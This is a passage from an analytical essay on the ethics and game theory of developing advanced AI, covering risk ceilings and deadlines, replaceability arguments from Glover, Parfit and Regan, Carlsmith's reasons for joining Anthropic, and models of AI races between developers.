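A fixed limit also doesn't reflect how long it takes to reach. If the risk starts at 30% and falls at 20% a year, it takes 13.5 years to get down to 2%. With a background hazard of 2.5% a year, the chance of success is then about 70%, no better than launching today. With a hazard of 0.1% a year, it is about 97%, within a percentage point of the best possible. Waiting to reach the same limit can therefore sacrifice almost nothing on the impersonal view but a great deal if only the living count.

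If the example developer adopted a 2% limit, it would launch after ten years instead of six. With a hazard of 2.5%, this plan is worth 89.5 instead of 90.5, a small loss for a rule that is much easier to state and check. But if its risk fell by only 5% a year, reaching 2% would take 40 years, and the plan would be worth about 74, less than the 85 from building at once. The developer therefore needs some idea of how quickly safety research can reduce the risk before it promises a limit.

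### A ceiling and a deadline

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies this difficulty for rules that a regulator might impose on a leading laboratory. He starts from four options put forward by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress:

- Companies stop improving their best models for a time and use all their computing power to serve customers.
- They reserve minimum shares of it for customers and for published safety research, for example 70% and 25%.
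- They use only older models for AI research, for example ones nine months behind the best.
- Outside assessors estimate the existential risk from each company, and the government caps it, for example at 1% a month.

With the first three, a regulator controls how the laboratory works, and the danger depends on how well safety research goes. A cap limits the danger and lets the length of the delay vary. It is also the hardest to enforce, because inspectors can look for computing power, but assessors have to estimate a risk that nobody can observe directly.

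Gan asks when a regulator can promise both a ceiling on monthly risk and a deadline for development. His scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, development takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance that humans irreversibly lose control. Both figures are judgements by the AI Futures Project, which also thinks a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. The deadline therefore allows 18 + 12 = 30 months, and each earlier milestone may also come at most a year later than it would at full speed.

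The monthly danger in his model, λ, is:

λ = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

Running a model of a given capability carries some danger each month, and each step towards a stronger model carries its own danger. Safety knowledge reduces both. Slowing down spreads the same steps over more months, and a dangerous model runs for longer. A slower pace therefore helps only if the laboratory uses the extra months to learn more about safety.

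The ceiling is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each. Without any safety knowledge, merely operating the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. To bring it down, S has to reach ln(2.82/0.0492) ≈ 4.05. A laboratory that put all its computing power into safety research would add at most 0.236 a month, so the work takes at least:

4.05/0.236 ≈ 17.2 months

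That fits within 30 months if safety research is at least 17.2/30, or about 57%, as productive as Gan assumes. If it is less productive than that, the regulator has to either break the ceiling or miss the deadline, whatever rule it uses.

This is only a minimum, since a laboratory that does nothing but safety research never builds the final model. Gan therefore tests a plan he calls "learn-then-replay". The laboratory devotes everything to safety for a year, then follows the path it would have taken at full speed, a year late. Its computing power doubles every six months, so after the delay it can do the postponed research with 12.5% of that power instead of 50% and use the rest for safety. The laboratory can keep both promises this way if safety research is at least 69% as productive as Gan assumes.

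At that level of productivity, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% in his main full-speed scenario. Customers receive nothing for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would otherwise have received over five years. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, a version with seven and a half months of learning meets both promises and loses 4.1% of that value.

Most of the improvement from 75% to 8% comes from what the laboratory learns, not from the ceiling. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling of 0.0492 for all 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77%, slightly worse than at full speed. The chance is much lower under learn-then-replay because the hazard reaches the ceiling only at the end. Anyone who proposes a monthly limit should therefore also state the total risk it allows.

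The value of a pause depends just as much on what the laboratory does during it. In Gan's model, if the laboratory uses all its computing power to serve customers, safety knowledge grows at half the usual rate, as staff learn from models already in use. If it moves its capability researchers' computing power to safety, knowledge grows at more than twice the usual rate, so a pause of the same length can add over four times as much safety knowledge.

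No one has measured how productive safety research is in these terms. Gan chose his figure so that a year's pause at the start would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, which is how he interprets another judgement by the AI Futures Project. He says his numbers are implications of those judgements, not estimates. He also assumes that the laboratory obeys the rule and that the danger ends when the final model arrives. The 75% is higher than the median answers in surveys of AI researchers, which are between 5% and 10%. Gan finds that a lower figure leaves his productivity limits unchanged, but only because he lowers the ceiling in proportion. If the regulator kept the same ceiling and every hazard were a quarter as large, the minimum would fall from 17.2 months to about 11.

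Gan would pause at the beginning, when the model is still fairly harmless, while Bostrom would move quickly to advanced AI and pause there. They disagree mainly because Gan's scenario treats a month of safety research as equally productive at every stage and assumes its results protect all later models. Bostrom expects research on the finished system to go much faster. Gan accepts that later research may be more productive, but points out that it comes too late to protect against earlier dangers. In his main scenario, if development runs at full speed, three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. A developer that plans to pause at the end has to go through much of that danger first, so before following Bostrom's advice it needs good evidence that early research won't protect later models.

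A regulator or developer can adjust the speed along the way instead of fixing it in advance. Gan cites a 2026 result by Koh and Sanguanmoo that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee across different ways of learning about a technology's dangers.

Suppose the example developer doesn't know whether its risk will fall at 20% or 5% a year. At 20%, it should wait about six years, until the risk is 4.4%. At 5%, it should wait a little over two years, until the risk is 13.3%, because further work would achieve too little. Either way, it should spend the next two years on safety research, after which the risk will be about 10% if progress is fast and 13.6% if it is slow. If the developer can measure its risk well enough to tell these apart, it can postpone choosing a launch date for two years and lose nothing.

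## Whether someone else would build it anyway

In most of the last section's calculations, the developer chooses its launch date as if nobody else could launch first. But people who build advanced AI often defend the decision by saying that if they don't build it, someone less careful will. A consequentialist has to take this appeal to replaceability seriously, though people have also used it to excuse a good deal of harm.

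### Acts that seem to make no difference

Glover's *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003), a Polish translation of his 1975 essay, describes a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that somebody else will do it if he doesn't. Glover points out that someone is always willing to work as a hired killer or run a gas chamber, so the same excuse would cover those jobs too. Most people wouldn't accept the excuse in those cases, but a consequentialist finds it hard to say what is wrong with it.

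A weaker excuse is that one's act makes too little difference to matter. Suppose 100 armed bandits raid a village where 100 people are each about to eat a bowl of 100 beans. If each bandit takes one bowl, each has harmed one villager. If each bandit instead takes a single bean from every bowl, no villager notices the loss of any one bean, but they all go hungry. Glover concludes that when harm builds up by degrees, each of 100 equal contributors has done a hundredth of it. Elections are different because the winner doesn't change by degrees, so a single vote can have no effect on who wins.

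The pace of AI research is more like the beans than the election, because each useful method a developer publishes brings advanced AI a little closer for everyone, and many small contributions can together bring it forward by years. A developer therefore can't excuse its contribution by saying that it is small, and has to show that someone else would have made the same one.

People often reply to the claim that someone else would do the work anyway by asking what would happen if everyone reasoned that way. Glover doesn't think this helps. If a scientist describes his act in full, as taking a weapons job that an equally qualified person would otherwise take, asking what would happen if everyone did the same leads to the same answer as considering his act alone. If the description leaves out what others will do, acting on the answer may have much worse results. A country might disarm because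 it would be best if every country did, and its enemies might then destroy it.

Glover is more hopeful that side effects can provide an answer. The scientist could have looked for more useful research, which the other applicants for the weapons job might not have done. His refusal might slightly change what his colleagues think of such work. If he takes the job intending to work slowly, he has to keep lying about it, and he will look like a hypocrite if he campaigns against chemical weapons. Side effects can also reinforce themselves, in what Glover calls spirals. When people start selling a currency, for example, others lose confidence and sell too.

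These effects aren't always enough to rule out taking the job, and Glover gives the example of a scientist with no influence, a large family and hardly any chance of other work. He also criticises what he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, that evil may come into the world, but not through me. Someone who follows it when refusing makes things worse avoids taking part in the evil but leaves other people worse off. A consequentialist developer therefore needs a better reason for refusing to build advanced AI than not wanting to be the one who builds it.

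Fairness might provide a reason not to build. Glover compares a man who stops helping to push a car uphill, which makes the others push harder, with a voter who stays at home, which burdens nobody. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), lecture notes on Glover's essay, objects that unfairness may be bad even if it burdens nobody. A consequentialist can agree by counting unfairness as a bad outcome. In any case, a developer that builds while others hold back does burden them, like the man who stops pushing, because it deprives them of much of the benefit of their restraint.

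### Harming people together

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argued that it is a mistake to credit each member of a group with a share of what the group achieves. Suppose a hundred miners are trapped, and four people can save them by standing on a platform to raise a lift. If a fifth person joins the four, his share is twenty lives, but he has saved nobody. He should go elsewhere if he can save ten people there. If only four people are available, however, each of them should join even if he could save fifty people elsewhere, because without him all hundred miners will die.

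A developer makes this mistake if it counts its share of the industry's safety research as a benefit of building, when other laboratories would have done that research anyway. So far, Parfit supports the appeal to replaceability.

Parfit thought it a mistake to look only at the effects of single acts. Suppose X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. Neither made a difference, given what the other did, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither acted wrongly. Parfit argued that they acted wrongly because together they killed him. Two developers who each launch a dangerous system because the other is about to are in a similar position, even if each is right that stopping alone would not have made the world safer.

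Parfit thinks a person can play a part in a death without acting wrongly. In another case, X tricks a man into drinking poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y can save someone else's life, but only by an act that also kills the poisoned man, instantly and painlessly. Parfit thinks Y should do it. He holds that the people who together cause a harm are the smallest group who could have prevented it by all acting differently, and here that group is X alone. By this reasoning, a careful developer does no wrong if it builds to reduce the danger from a reckless rival who would launch no matter what anyone else did. But if the rival is hurrying because of the developer, the two are more like the men who fired together.

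Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, starts from the ideas that each person should do whatever has the best consequences in her circumstances and that each group should do the same, both of which appeal to utilitarians. He shows that every person in a group can meet this standard while the group does not. *Co-operative Utilitarianism*, a short account of his argument, gives an example in which two people, Whiff and Poof, can each push or not push.

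| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff doesn't push | 0 | 6 |

If neither person pushes, each has done the best he could given the other's choice, because pushing alone would have produced 0. But if both had pushed, they would have produced 10. Two AI developers can face the same problem when deciding whether to hold back until AI is safer. If both race ahead, each can be right that holding back alone would have been worse, even though both holding back would have been best.

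Regan proves that no theory that only tells people which acts to choose can guarantee that its followers will produce the best results they could as a group. His own theory also tells them how to decide. Each person should first find out who else is willing and able to cooperate, and then do her part in the best plan for that group, given how everyone outside it will behave. In Regan's example, Whiff shouldn't push his button if Poof won't push his. The theory therefore doesn't require a developer to hold back alone, but it does require the developer to find out whether its rivals would cooperate rather than assume they won't.

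Whether rivals are willing to build advanced AI may depend partly on the developer's own reasoning. Hayward (2023), in *Doing Our "Best"?*, points out that other people also act on what they think they ought to do, so moral reasons help shape the world we are reacting to. If a respected developer announces that advanced AI is inevitable, it gives its rivals a reason to build it.

### The case for a careful developer

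OpenAI's 2018 charter argued that the organisation had to be at the cutting edge of AI to influence AI's effect on society, since policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models similarly describes the company's strategy as a calculated bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others.

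If a careful developer builds the first advanced AI, that AI is less likely to cause a catastrophe. Even if the developer never leads, it can study the newest models from the inside and share what it learns. It may also have more influence on rules than a company that has stopped building advanced AI. For example, Anthropic's 2023 policy of tying safeguards to its models' abilities seems to have encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar policies.

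The philosopher Joe Carlsmith worked for almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, before he joined Anthropic in late 2025 to help design Claude's character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he explains the move, speaking only for himself. He thinks companies at the frontier are unusually well placed to do safety research on the latest models, show the public how those models can misbehave, and argue for regulation or a pause with inside knowledge. He expects Anthropic to do more of this than most, and thinks the benefits probably outweigh the harm it does by adding to the AI race. But he distrusts arguments that rely on the company doing these things when they would seriously damage its business.

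Carlsmith also thinks there is a double-digit percentage chance that this technology will destroy humanity's entire future. He believes that no developer, including Anthropic, has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that its medical and economic benefits don't currently justify the risk. He thinks this is probably true even for someone who cares only about herself, because she would do better to wait at least a few years. The only viable justification he sees for trying to build it is that someone else may build it anyway.

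Carlsmith's case for building depends entirely on whether someone else would build advanced AI anyway. The example developer has another reason to build, because it values building at 85 and a world in which nobody builds at 60. A developer who valued that world at 90 would, like Carlsmith, prefer that nobody built advanced AI, and could justify building it only if a rival would otherwise do so.

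### How entering changes the race

Critics reply that a careful developer speeds up the race by joining it, because it gives rivals a reason to hurry and attracts money and talented researchers that might otherwise have gone elsewhere. Zvi Mowshowitz makes this objection to Anthropic, and Carlsmith accepts that the company's researchers have helped to speed up progress, for example through Amodei's work on early GPT models. Even safety research can speed up progress. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers, made models easier to control but also helped companies turn them into chatbots they could sell.

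A careful developer may also make the technology seem more respectable. If people known for worrying about AI build it themselves, politicians may conclude that it can't be very dangerous. Carlsmith worries that his joining Anthropic will make people trust the company too much, and he wrote his essay partly to explain the limits of his endorsement.

A developer that builds advanced AI also loses the chance to warn people by publicly refusing to build it. If a company could build advanced AI but declined and explained why, people would have reason to believe its warning, because it would be giving up a fortune. Warnings from a company that sells the technology are less persuasive.

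One refusal would probably change little, but Parfit argues that we shouldn't ignore small chances when they affect a great many people. He estimates that a voter in a large, closely divided American state has about one chance in a hundred million of deciding a presidential election. Voting can still be worthwhile, because the result affects 200 million people. If a public refusal had one chance in 10,000 of preventing a catastrophe that would kill eight billion people, it would save 800,000 lives on average. The developer must also count small chances in favour of building, such as the chance that its own researchers will discover how to make AI safe.

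Developers may also be wrong about who is most careful. Several companies can each enter the race believing they are the most careful, but at most one can be right.

### Whether the example developer should enter

Suppose the rival will build if the example developer stays out. The rival's risk of catastrophe is 30%, so abstaining is worth 70. If the developer enters, it has a 40% chance of getting there first, but competition raises everyone's risk by r percentage points. Since a safe transition is worth 100, each extra point of risk lowers the expected value by 1:

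EV(enter) = 0.4 × 85 + 0.6 × 70 − r = 76 − r

Entering is better than abstaining if r is below 6. How the developer rates the present doesn't affect this comparison, because somebody builds advanced AI either way. Two developers who disagree about whose good counts can therefore agree about whether to enter.

More generally, let q be the developer's chance of leading, and d the number of percentage points by which its launch would be safer than the rival's. It should enter only if:

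r < q × d

The table gives the highest acceptable r for several values of q and d.

| Chance of leading | 15 points safer | 7.5 points safer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 40% | 6 | 3 |
| 70% | 10.5 | 5.25 |

The second column applies to a developer that thinks it is equally likely to be 15 points safer than its rival or no safer.

It is hard to increase q without reducing d, because safety work takes time and staff that the developer could use to catch up. Suppose the developer skips some tests, which raises its chance of leading to 60% but also raises its risk to 22%. It is then only 8 points safer than the rival, and the limit on r falls from 6 to 4.8, so the extra chance of leading isn't worth the loss of safety.

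The developer should estimate the 40% from how far behind it would start and how much money, computing power and skilled staff it could get. Bostrom thinks the leading developers are only a few months apart, so a strong entrant might well overtake them. But the developer shouldn't count cases where its lead is so small that it has to launch before finishing its safety work, because its risk would then be more than 15%.

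Evidence about r is harder to find because nobody can observe what would have happened if the developer had stayed out. The developer can check whether rivals sped up their plans after earlier companies entered, and whether its investors would have put their money into AI anyway. Carlsmith says he feels worse about the current situation when he imagines it without Anthropic, but warns that one also has to imagine what its staff would be doing instead. r is smaller than it looks if they would be speeding up a rival, and larger if they would be working on safety elsewhere. The developer should also subtract any risk it removes by persuading rivals to adopt better safeguards, which could make r negative.

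The developer can estimate how much risk it would add by bringing the launch forward. Suppose that safety research reduces the risk at 20% a year, as in the last section, and that entering brings the launch forward by a year. The rival's risk would then be about 36.6% instead of 30%, and the developer's own risk would be 18.3% instead of 15%. Weighting these increases by each one's chance of leading gives an r of about 5.3, which cancels almost all the benefit of entering. Bringing the launch forward by about 13 months would cancel all of it, even if competition made nobody careless.

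A developer can keep r lower by staying behind the frontier. Carlsmith says that Anthropic once took costly steps to avoid pushing the frontier forward, and that some early investors apparently thought it had committed to this, a commitment that would conflict with what it does now. But a developer that always stays behind the frontier is unlikely to become the leader, so it has to justify entering by its research and its influence.

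Suppose that a public refusal has a probability s of making the rival as careful as the developer, perhaps because a government steps in. Abstaining is then worth 70 + 15s, and entering is better only if:

r < 6 − 15s

If s is 20%, the limit on r is 3. If s is 40%, the developer should enter only if doing so would lower everyone's risk. A refusal that stopped the rival from building at all would be worth even more to someone who rated the present at 90, because it would replace an outcome worth 70 with one worth 90. The example developer would regret stopping the rival, because it rates the present at only 60. Given that rating, it must prefer a launch by the less careful rival, with a 30% risk of catastrophe, to a world without advanced AI.

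Leaving the race is a different decision from entering it. Suppose entry has raised everyone's risk by 10 points, so that entering was worth 66 and the developer should have stayed out. If it leaves now, the investors and rivals it attracted may remain, and the risk may fall by only 2 points. Leaving would then be worth 62, and staying 66. So a company can be right to stay open even if it should never have started. Carlsmith doesn't think Anthropic should shut down on its own now, but he thinks that at some point it may be right for it to drop out and turn to advocacy, or to safety research that it shares publicly. He wishes he were more confident that it would.

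### Taking a job at an AI company

A person deciding whether to work for an AI company can use the same reasoning. She should compare what would happen if she took the job with what would happen if the next candidate took it and she did something else. Even if many others want the job, she would probably add to what the company achieves, because companies try to hire the best candidate and high salaries suggest that skilled people are scarce. If the work is harmful, her skill would add to the harm.

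According to Carlsmith, an employee strengthens, as a first approximation, whatever her employer is doing, so she should expect to do harm at a harmful company. But her particular job may be an exception. He knows people who work on safety at institutions he considers much more likely than Anthropic to be harmful overall, and he thinks they are right to work there. He therefore doesn't base his own choice solely on whether Anthropic does more good than harm.

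Suppose a safety researcher would reduce the example developer's own risk by 0.02 percentage points, and the next candidate would reduce it by 0.015. The difference of 0.005 points matters only if the developer leads. At a 40% chance of that, hiring her instead lowers the risk by 0.002 points on average, or 160,000 lives out of eight billion. If she also speeds up the race enough to add 0.002 points to everyone's risk, her work has no net benefit. Nobody can measure such small effects, so she has to judge by the kind of work she would do. Training larger models probably speeds up the race more than testing finished ones for dangerous abilities.

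She should also consider her alternatives. One reader told Carlsmith that his essay read like a justification for not working at Anthropic, and that he had ignored campaigning for an international treaty to restrain all the companies. Carlsmith agrees that restraint is extremely important. But he thinks researchers also need to learn how to make AI safe, which many proposed pauses are meant to give them time to do, and that people inside companies can help bring about restraint by sharing evidence of danger. This is a good argument for having some safety researchers inside AI companies, but a weaker one for adding another to Anthropic, where Carlsmith acknowledges that safety researchers may already be too concentrated.

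A job can also affect the employee's judgement. A reader of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* on the forum LessWrong asked why Carlsmith was comfortable accepting shares in the company, when someone in his role might have to conclude that further training was unsafe and lose a lot of money as a result. Carlsmith intends to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave or have the shares lose value, though he admits that some risk remains. Refusing the shares would protect his judgement better, since people may dislike losing a fortune even if they can afford it.

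Carlsmith also agreed with Anthropic that he would need its approval only for public writing about his work there. He would consider it a strong reason to leave if he couldn't do roughly the public writing he wanted. Anyone who takes such a job would do well to decide in advance what would make them resign.

### Judging risk by what rivals have released

Developers' safety policies generally require stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. Some also let a company relax its safeguards if a rival has gone ahead without them. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed this if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to confirm first that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other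 developer's. Anthropic's October 2024 policy contained a similar provision, on the grounds that the company itself would add little to the risk in such a case.

A single judgement of this kind can be sound. If a rival's model already gives anyone instructions for making a pathogen, a developer that withholds them protects hardly anyone. The judgement is most reliable if the rival has published its model's weights, since a rival that only sells access might still withdraw the model or add safeguards.

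The total risk can become large when many developers each consider only the risk their own system adds. Suppose each system released without safeguards has an independent 10% chance of enabling a catastrophe. The first adds 10 percentage points to the total risk. The second adds only 9, because there is already a 10% chance that the first will enable a catastrophe. The fifth adds about 6.6, which brings the total to 41%. A developer willing to add up to 7 points would refuse to release any of the first four systems but would release the fifth, because a system adds less risk when the existing risk is higher.

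Standards can also slip in small steps. If each developer accepts a system one percentage point riskier than the riskiest one already available, ten releases can raise the accepted risk from 5% to 15%. Like the bandits who each take one bean from every bowl, the developers together do something that none of them would have considered doing alone. OpenAI's condition that it remain more protective than its rival would prevent this, but every developer could still relax its safeguards until they were only slightly better than those of the least careful company.

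A developer can guard against this by estimating both the total risk from all companies' systems and the risk its own release would add, and by keeping that total under a fixed limit like Aaronson's.

A developer should compare a launch with its own alternatives as well as with what its rivals would do. Suppose the example developer could launch a hastily built system with a 29% risk of catastrophe. If the rival would otherwise launch a system with a 30% risk, the hasty launch is an improvement, worth 71 instead of 70. But the developer could also launch its present design, which has a 15% risk and is worth 85. If it has time to launch that design before the rival launches, the rival's recklessness doesn't justify launching the hastily built system.

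## Holding back when rivals may not

For the example developer, waiting to run a perfect test is worth 92 as long as nobody else launches in the meantime. If the rival builds first, with its 30% risk of catastrophe, the outcome is worth only 70. Let c be the chance that the rival overtakes the developer during the wait:

EV(wait and test) = 92 × (1 − c) + 70 × c = 92 − 22c

Building now is worth 85, so the developer should wait only if c is below 7/22, or about 32%. That threshold depends on how bad it would be for the rival to build first.

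| Value if the rival builds first | Highest acceptable chance of being overtaken |
|---|---|
| 40 | 13% |
| 70 | 32% |
| 80 | 58% |
| 85 | Any |

Someone who expects the rival to lock in an oppressive regime might value a launch by the rival at 40. If the rival is as careful as the developer, a launch by the rival is also worth 85, and the developer should wait whatever the odds. A developer that overrates its own care compared with its rival's will therefore wait too little.

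The limit also restricts how long the developer can wait. Suppose the rival has the same chance of launching each month if it hasn't launched already. If the rival would take six months on average, the developer can spend a little over two months on its test. A year-long test is worthwhile only if the rival would take more than about two years and seven months on average.

### Two kinds of race

The rival's decision may depend on what it expects the developer to do, so c depends partly on the developer. Suppose both companies could launch now, and each believes its own design carries a 15% risk and the other's a 30% risk. If both build at once, each has an even chance of being first, so each values that outcome at the average of 85 and 70, or 77.5. The table shows what each combination of choices is worth to either company, by its own estimates.

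| | The other company waits | The other company builds now |
|---|---|---|
| Wait and test | 92 | 70 |
| Build now | 85 | 77.5 |

Each company does best to wait if the other waits, and to build if the other builds. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Each should wait if it thinks the other is less than about 48% likely to build. This limit is higher than 32% because a company that builds now may still lose the race, so it gives up less by waiting.

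Now suppose both companies count only people alive today and expect a safe transition to give those people 1,400 years of life. As before, that lowers the value of waiting to about 83.5.

| | The other company waits | The other company builds now |
|---|---|---|
| Wait and test | 83.5 | 70 |
| Build now | 85 | 77.5 |

Only one figure has changed, but each company now does better by building, whether or not the other builds. Both end up with 77.5, when they could have had 83.5 if both had waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement to wait would need a penalty because each company would gain by breaking it. In the assurance game, each company will keep the agreement willingly if it is confident that the other will.

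*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues against treating the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, as people who call it an arms race often do. Whether a company should race depends on how much it expects to gain by being first and how dangerous it thinks the race is. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that advocates of racing get both estimates wrong, because racing would greatly increase the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear instability, and the winner might not gain a decisive advantage. It adds that fear of a rival gaining such an advantage is as good a reason to seek an agreement as to race. That is true only if each side can check that the other is keeping the agreement.

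### The first model of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build AI in which each team has a certain ability and gives up some speed for safety. The team with the highest score, its ability minus its safety level, builds AI first. If the winner's safety level is s, between 0 and 1, a disaster happens with probability 1 − s and leaves every team with nothing. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team considers losing the race as bad as a disaster.

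Suppose that there are two teams, that they know each other's ability, and that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the other team can win by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. It gains by doing this if:

s − Δ > (1 − e) × s

s > Δ/e

The leader therefore has to keep its safety level at or below Δ/e. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, that chance falls to 60%, and if enmity is 0.2 or less, the leader can be perfectly safe.

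*Racing to the Precipice* finds that more teams and more enmity between them can both increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, the danger also grows as teams learn more about each other. This is probably because, under the formula, a leader that knows its rival is right behind can take almost no safety precautions without losing its lead.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that a company may prefer a rival's success to a disaster, perhaps because a disaster would threaten the wider economy. A windfall clause, a promise to share extremely large profits, could strengthen that preference by giving the losers something to gain.

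The example developer has no enmity, because it values a safe transition at 100 no matter who brings it about. It is tempted to hurry only because it thinks the rival is less careful. So two well-meaning companies can race even if neither wants to win for its own sake. Sharing profits wouldn't help them, but good evidence about each other's safety work might.

### How far a race goes

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level once. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models two companies that watch each other and decide at every moment whether to continue developing their technology. Each company's technology improves steadily until the company stops for good. Its profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either company is still pushing the frontier forward, a disaster could permanently end both companies'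 profits. Once both have stopped, they can safely go on earning from what they have built.

Let π be a company's profit and λ the rate at which disasters arrive. A company that is level with its rival, and expects the rival to stay where it is, should stop when:

(proportional growth in π from its own progress) ≤ λ

If another year of progress would raise profits by 30% but disasters arrive at a rate of 40% a year, the company should stop.

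When the companies can see each other's decisions immediately, the race never goes past the first point where this condition holds. If one company stops there, the other sees it and has no reason to continue alone. Each knows this in advance, so each can stop without fear of being left behind.

The race also can't end too early. If both companies planned to stop while progress was still very profitable, each would gain by carrying on alone after the other stopped. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the leading company always goes at least as far as it would if its rival had never started.

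In one of their examples, the companies compete for shares of a prize that grows with the winner's own technology. The figures below follow from one set of their illustrative values, with time in years. The disaster rate starts at 20% a year and grows at 40% a year.

| Stopping point | Years of progress | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| Best for both companies, if they could commit to it | 1.0 | 22% |
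| Earliest point at which the race can end | 1.9 | 44% |
| Latest point at which the race can end | 3.5 | 78% |

For values like these, they compute an equilibrium in which both companies continue to the latest point. Both would be better off if they could commit to stopping after a year, but at that stage each would rather continue whatever the other does. Later, when the danger is greater, each prefers to stop if the other stops. If the companies survive that long, a race that begins like a prisoner's dilemma can therefore become an assurance game.

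These companies care only about their own profits. A consequentialist developer, which also counts the harm to everyone else, would want to stop much earlier. But it can't expect a profit-seeking rival to stop too until the danger is large compared with the rival's profits.

### Delay and distrust

A company may not learn at once that its rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a random delay before the news arrives. During the delay, the company that stopped falls behind, and the danger continues because its rival is still developing AI.

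They illustrate this with a race so dangerous that a disaster would take only a year to arrive on average. Progress raises a company's own profits at a rate α of 50% a year and lowers its rival's at a rate β of 25%. Future profits lose value at a rate r of 10% a year. If news travels more slowly than a certain rate, the companies can get stuck in a race that neither ever leaves, because stopping alone never pays. That rate is:

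rα/(λ − α + β) = 0.1 × 0.5/(1 − 0.5 + 0.25) = 1/15

This corresponds to an average delay of 15 years. With a disaster rate of 0.6 instead of 1, the longest safe delay would be seven years. When news travels fast enough, the companies always stop eventually, but they may go somewhat too far because each wants the other to stop first. As the delay gets shorter, the limit on this overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion.

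Distrust is more dangerous than delay. Suppose each company thinks the other might be the kind that would never stop, whatever the danger. With the same illustrative values and an average delay of two years, the outcome depends on how likely each company thinks the other is to be rational, and so willing to stop when that makes sense.

| Chance that the other company is rational | What rational companies do |
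|---|---|
| Below about 9% | They never stop, and a disaster is certain |
| About 9% to 17% | They may both stop at once, or they may both race for ever |
| Above about 17% | They may still race for ever, but this becomes less likely as trust grows |

If each company thinks the other is 50% likely to be rational, two rational companies will race forever at most about 4% of the time. These thresholds are low only because the race is so dangerous. With a disaster rate of 0.6, the same formulas imply that the companies will always race until disaster unless each thinks the other is at least about 38% likely to be rational.

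Faster news of whether a rival has stopped can at first make things worse between companies that distrust each other. Suppose two companies have agreed to stop on the same day. If that news takes years to arrive, a company that keeps going while it waits runs a great risk. If the news will arrive within months, the company may prefer to carry on until it has proof that its rival has stopped, and if both companies do this, neither stops.

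This problem is solved if each company learns very quickly when the other stops. Stopping first is then worthwhile, because a rational rival will soon see the stop and follow. The table shows the results when each company thinks there is about an 8% chance that the other is rational.

| Average delay before a stop becomes known | Result |
|---|---|
| More than about 2.3 years | An agreed date can work, but so can racing for ever |
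| About 7 months to 2.3 years | The companies always race to ruin |
| Less than about 7 months | Stopping first can pay, so racing for ever becomes less likely |

A developer that makes its pause visible should therefore try to let rivals confirm it within weeks, and consider what else it reveals in doing so. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the danger came from teams knowing each other's abilities. Rivals who want to coordinate need to know whether a company has stopped, and an inspector could confirm that without publishing how far ahead the company is.

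Fudenberg and Koh's results depend on stops being permanent, which real pauses seldom are. They note that if companies could resume, the threat of resuming might keep a race going past the paper's upper limit, or it might help companies stop earlier by deterring each from breaking an agreement to stop. They also consider dangers that continue after development ends. Companies then stop when the danger is growing fast enough, but a severe, constant danger won't make them stop, because stopping wouldn't remove it. Companies might therefore have less reason to hold back in a world already full of hazardous AI systems.

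### The number of companies

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies how companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed, and the first AGI is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Above a certain number of companies, they all keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Wioletta Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would harm a company whether or not it had taken part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

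*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion using a model from finance, and calls the conditions under which companies rush into a losing investment the "suicide region". A company's decision to race is therefore poor evidence that it thinks the race is worthwhile, and does not show that its warnings are insincere.

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each company more resources always brings AGI closer. When there are few companies, the extra resources also make a catastrophe less likely, because each company can put more into safety, but when there are many, they make one more likely. Limits on computing power could therefore increase the risk of catastrophe in an industry with only a few developers. Mergers would reduce the pressure to race but also concentrate power, so a developer worried about lock-in has to weigh that danger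 against the danger of racing.

According to UChicago Harris, if a company can convincingly commit to moving more slowly, its rivals should slow down too. A cautious developer therefore has more reason for hope than in the example, where c is fixed. But rivals have to believe the commitment, and a company can easily announce that it will put safety first while spending its money on speed.

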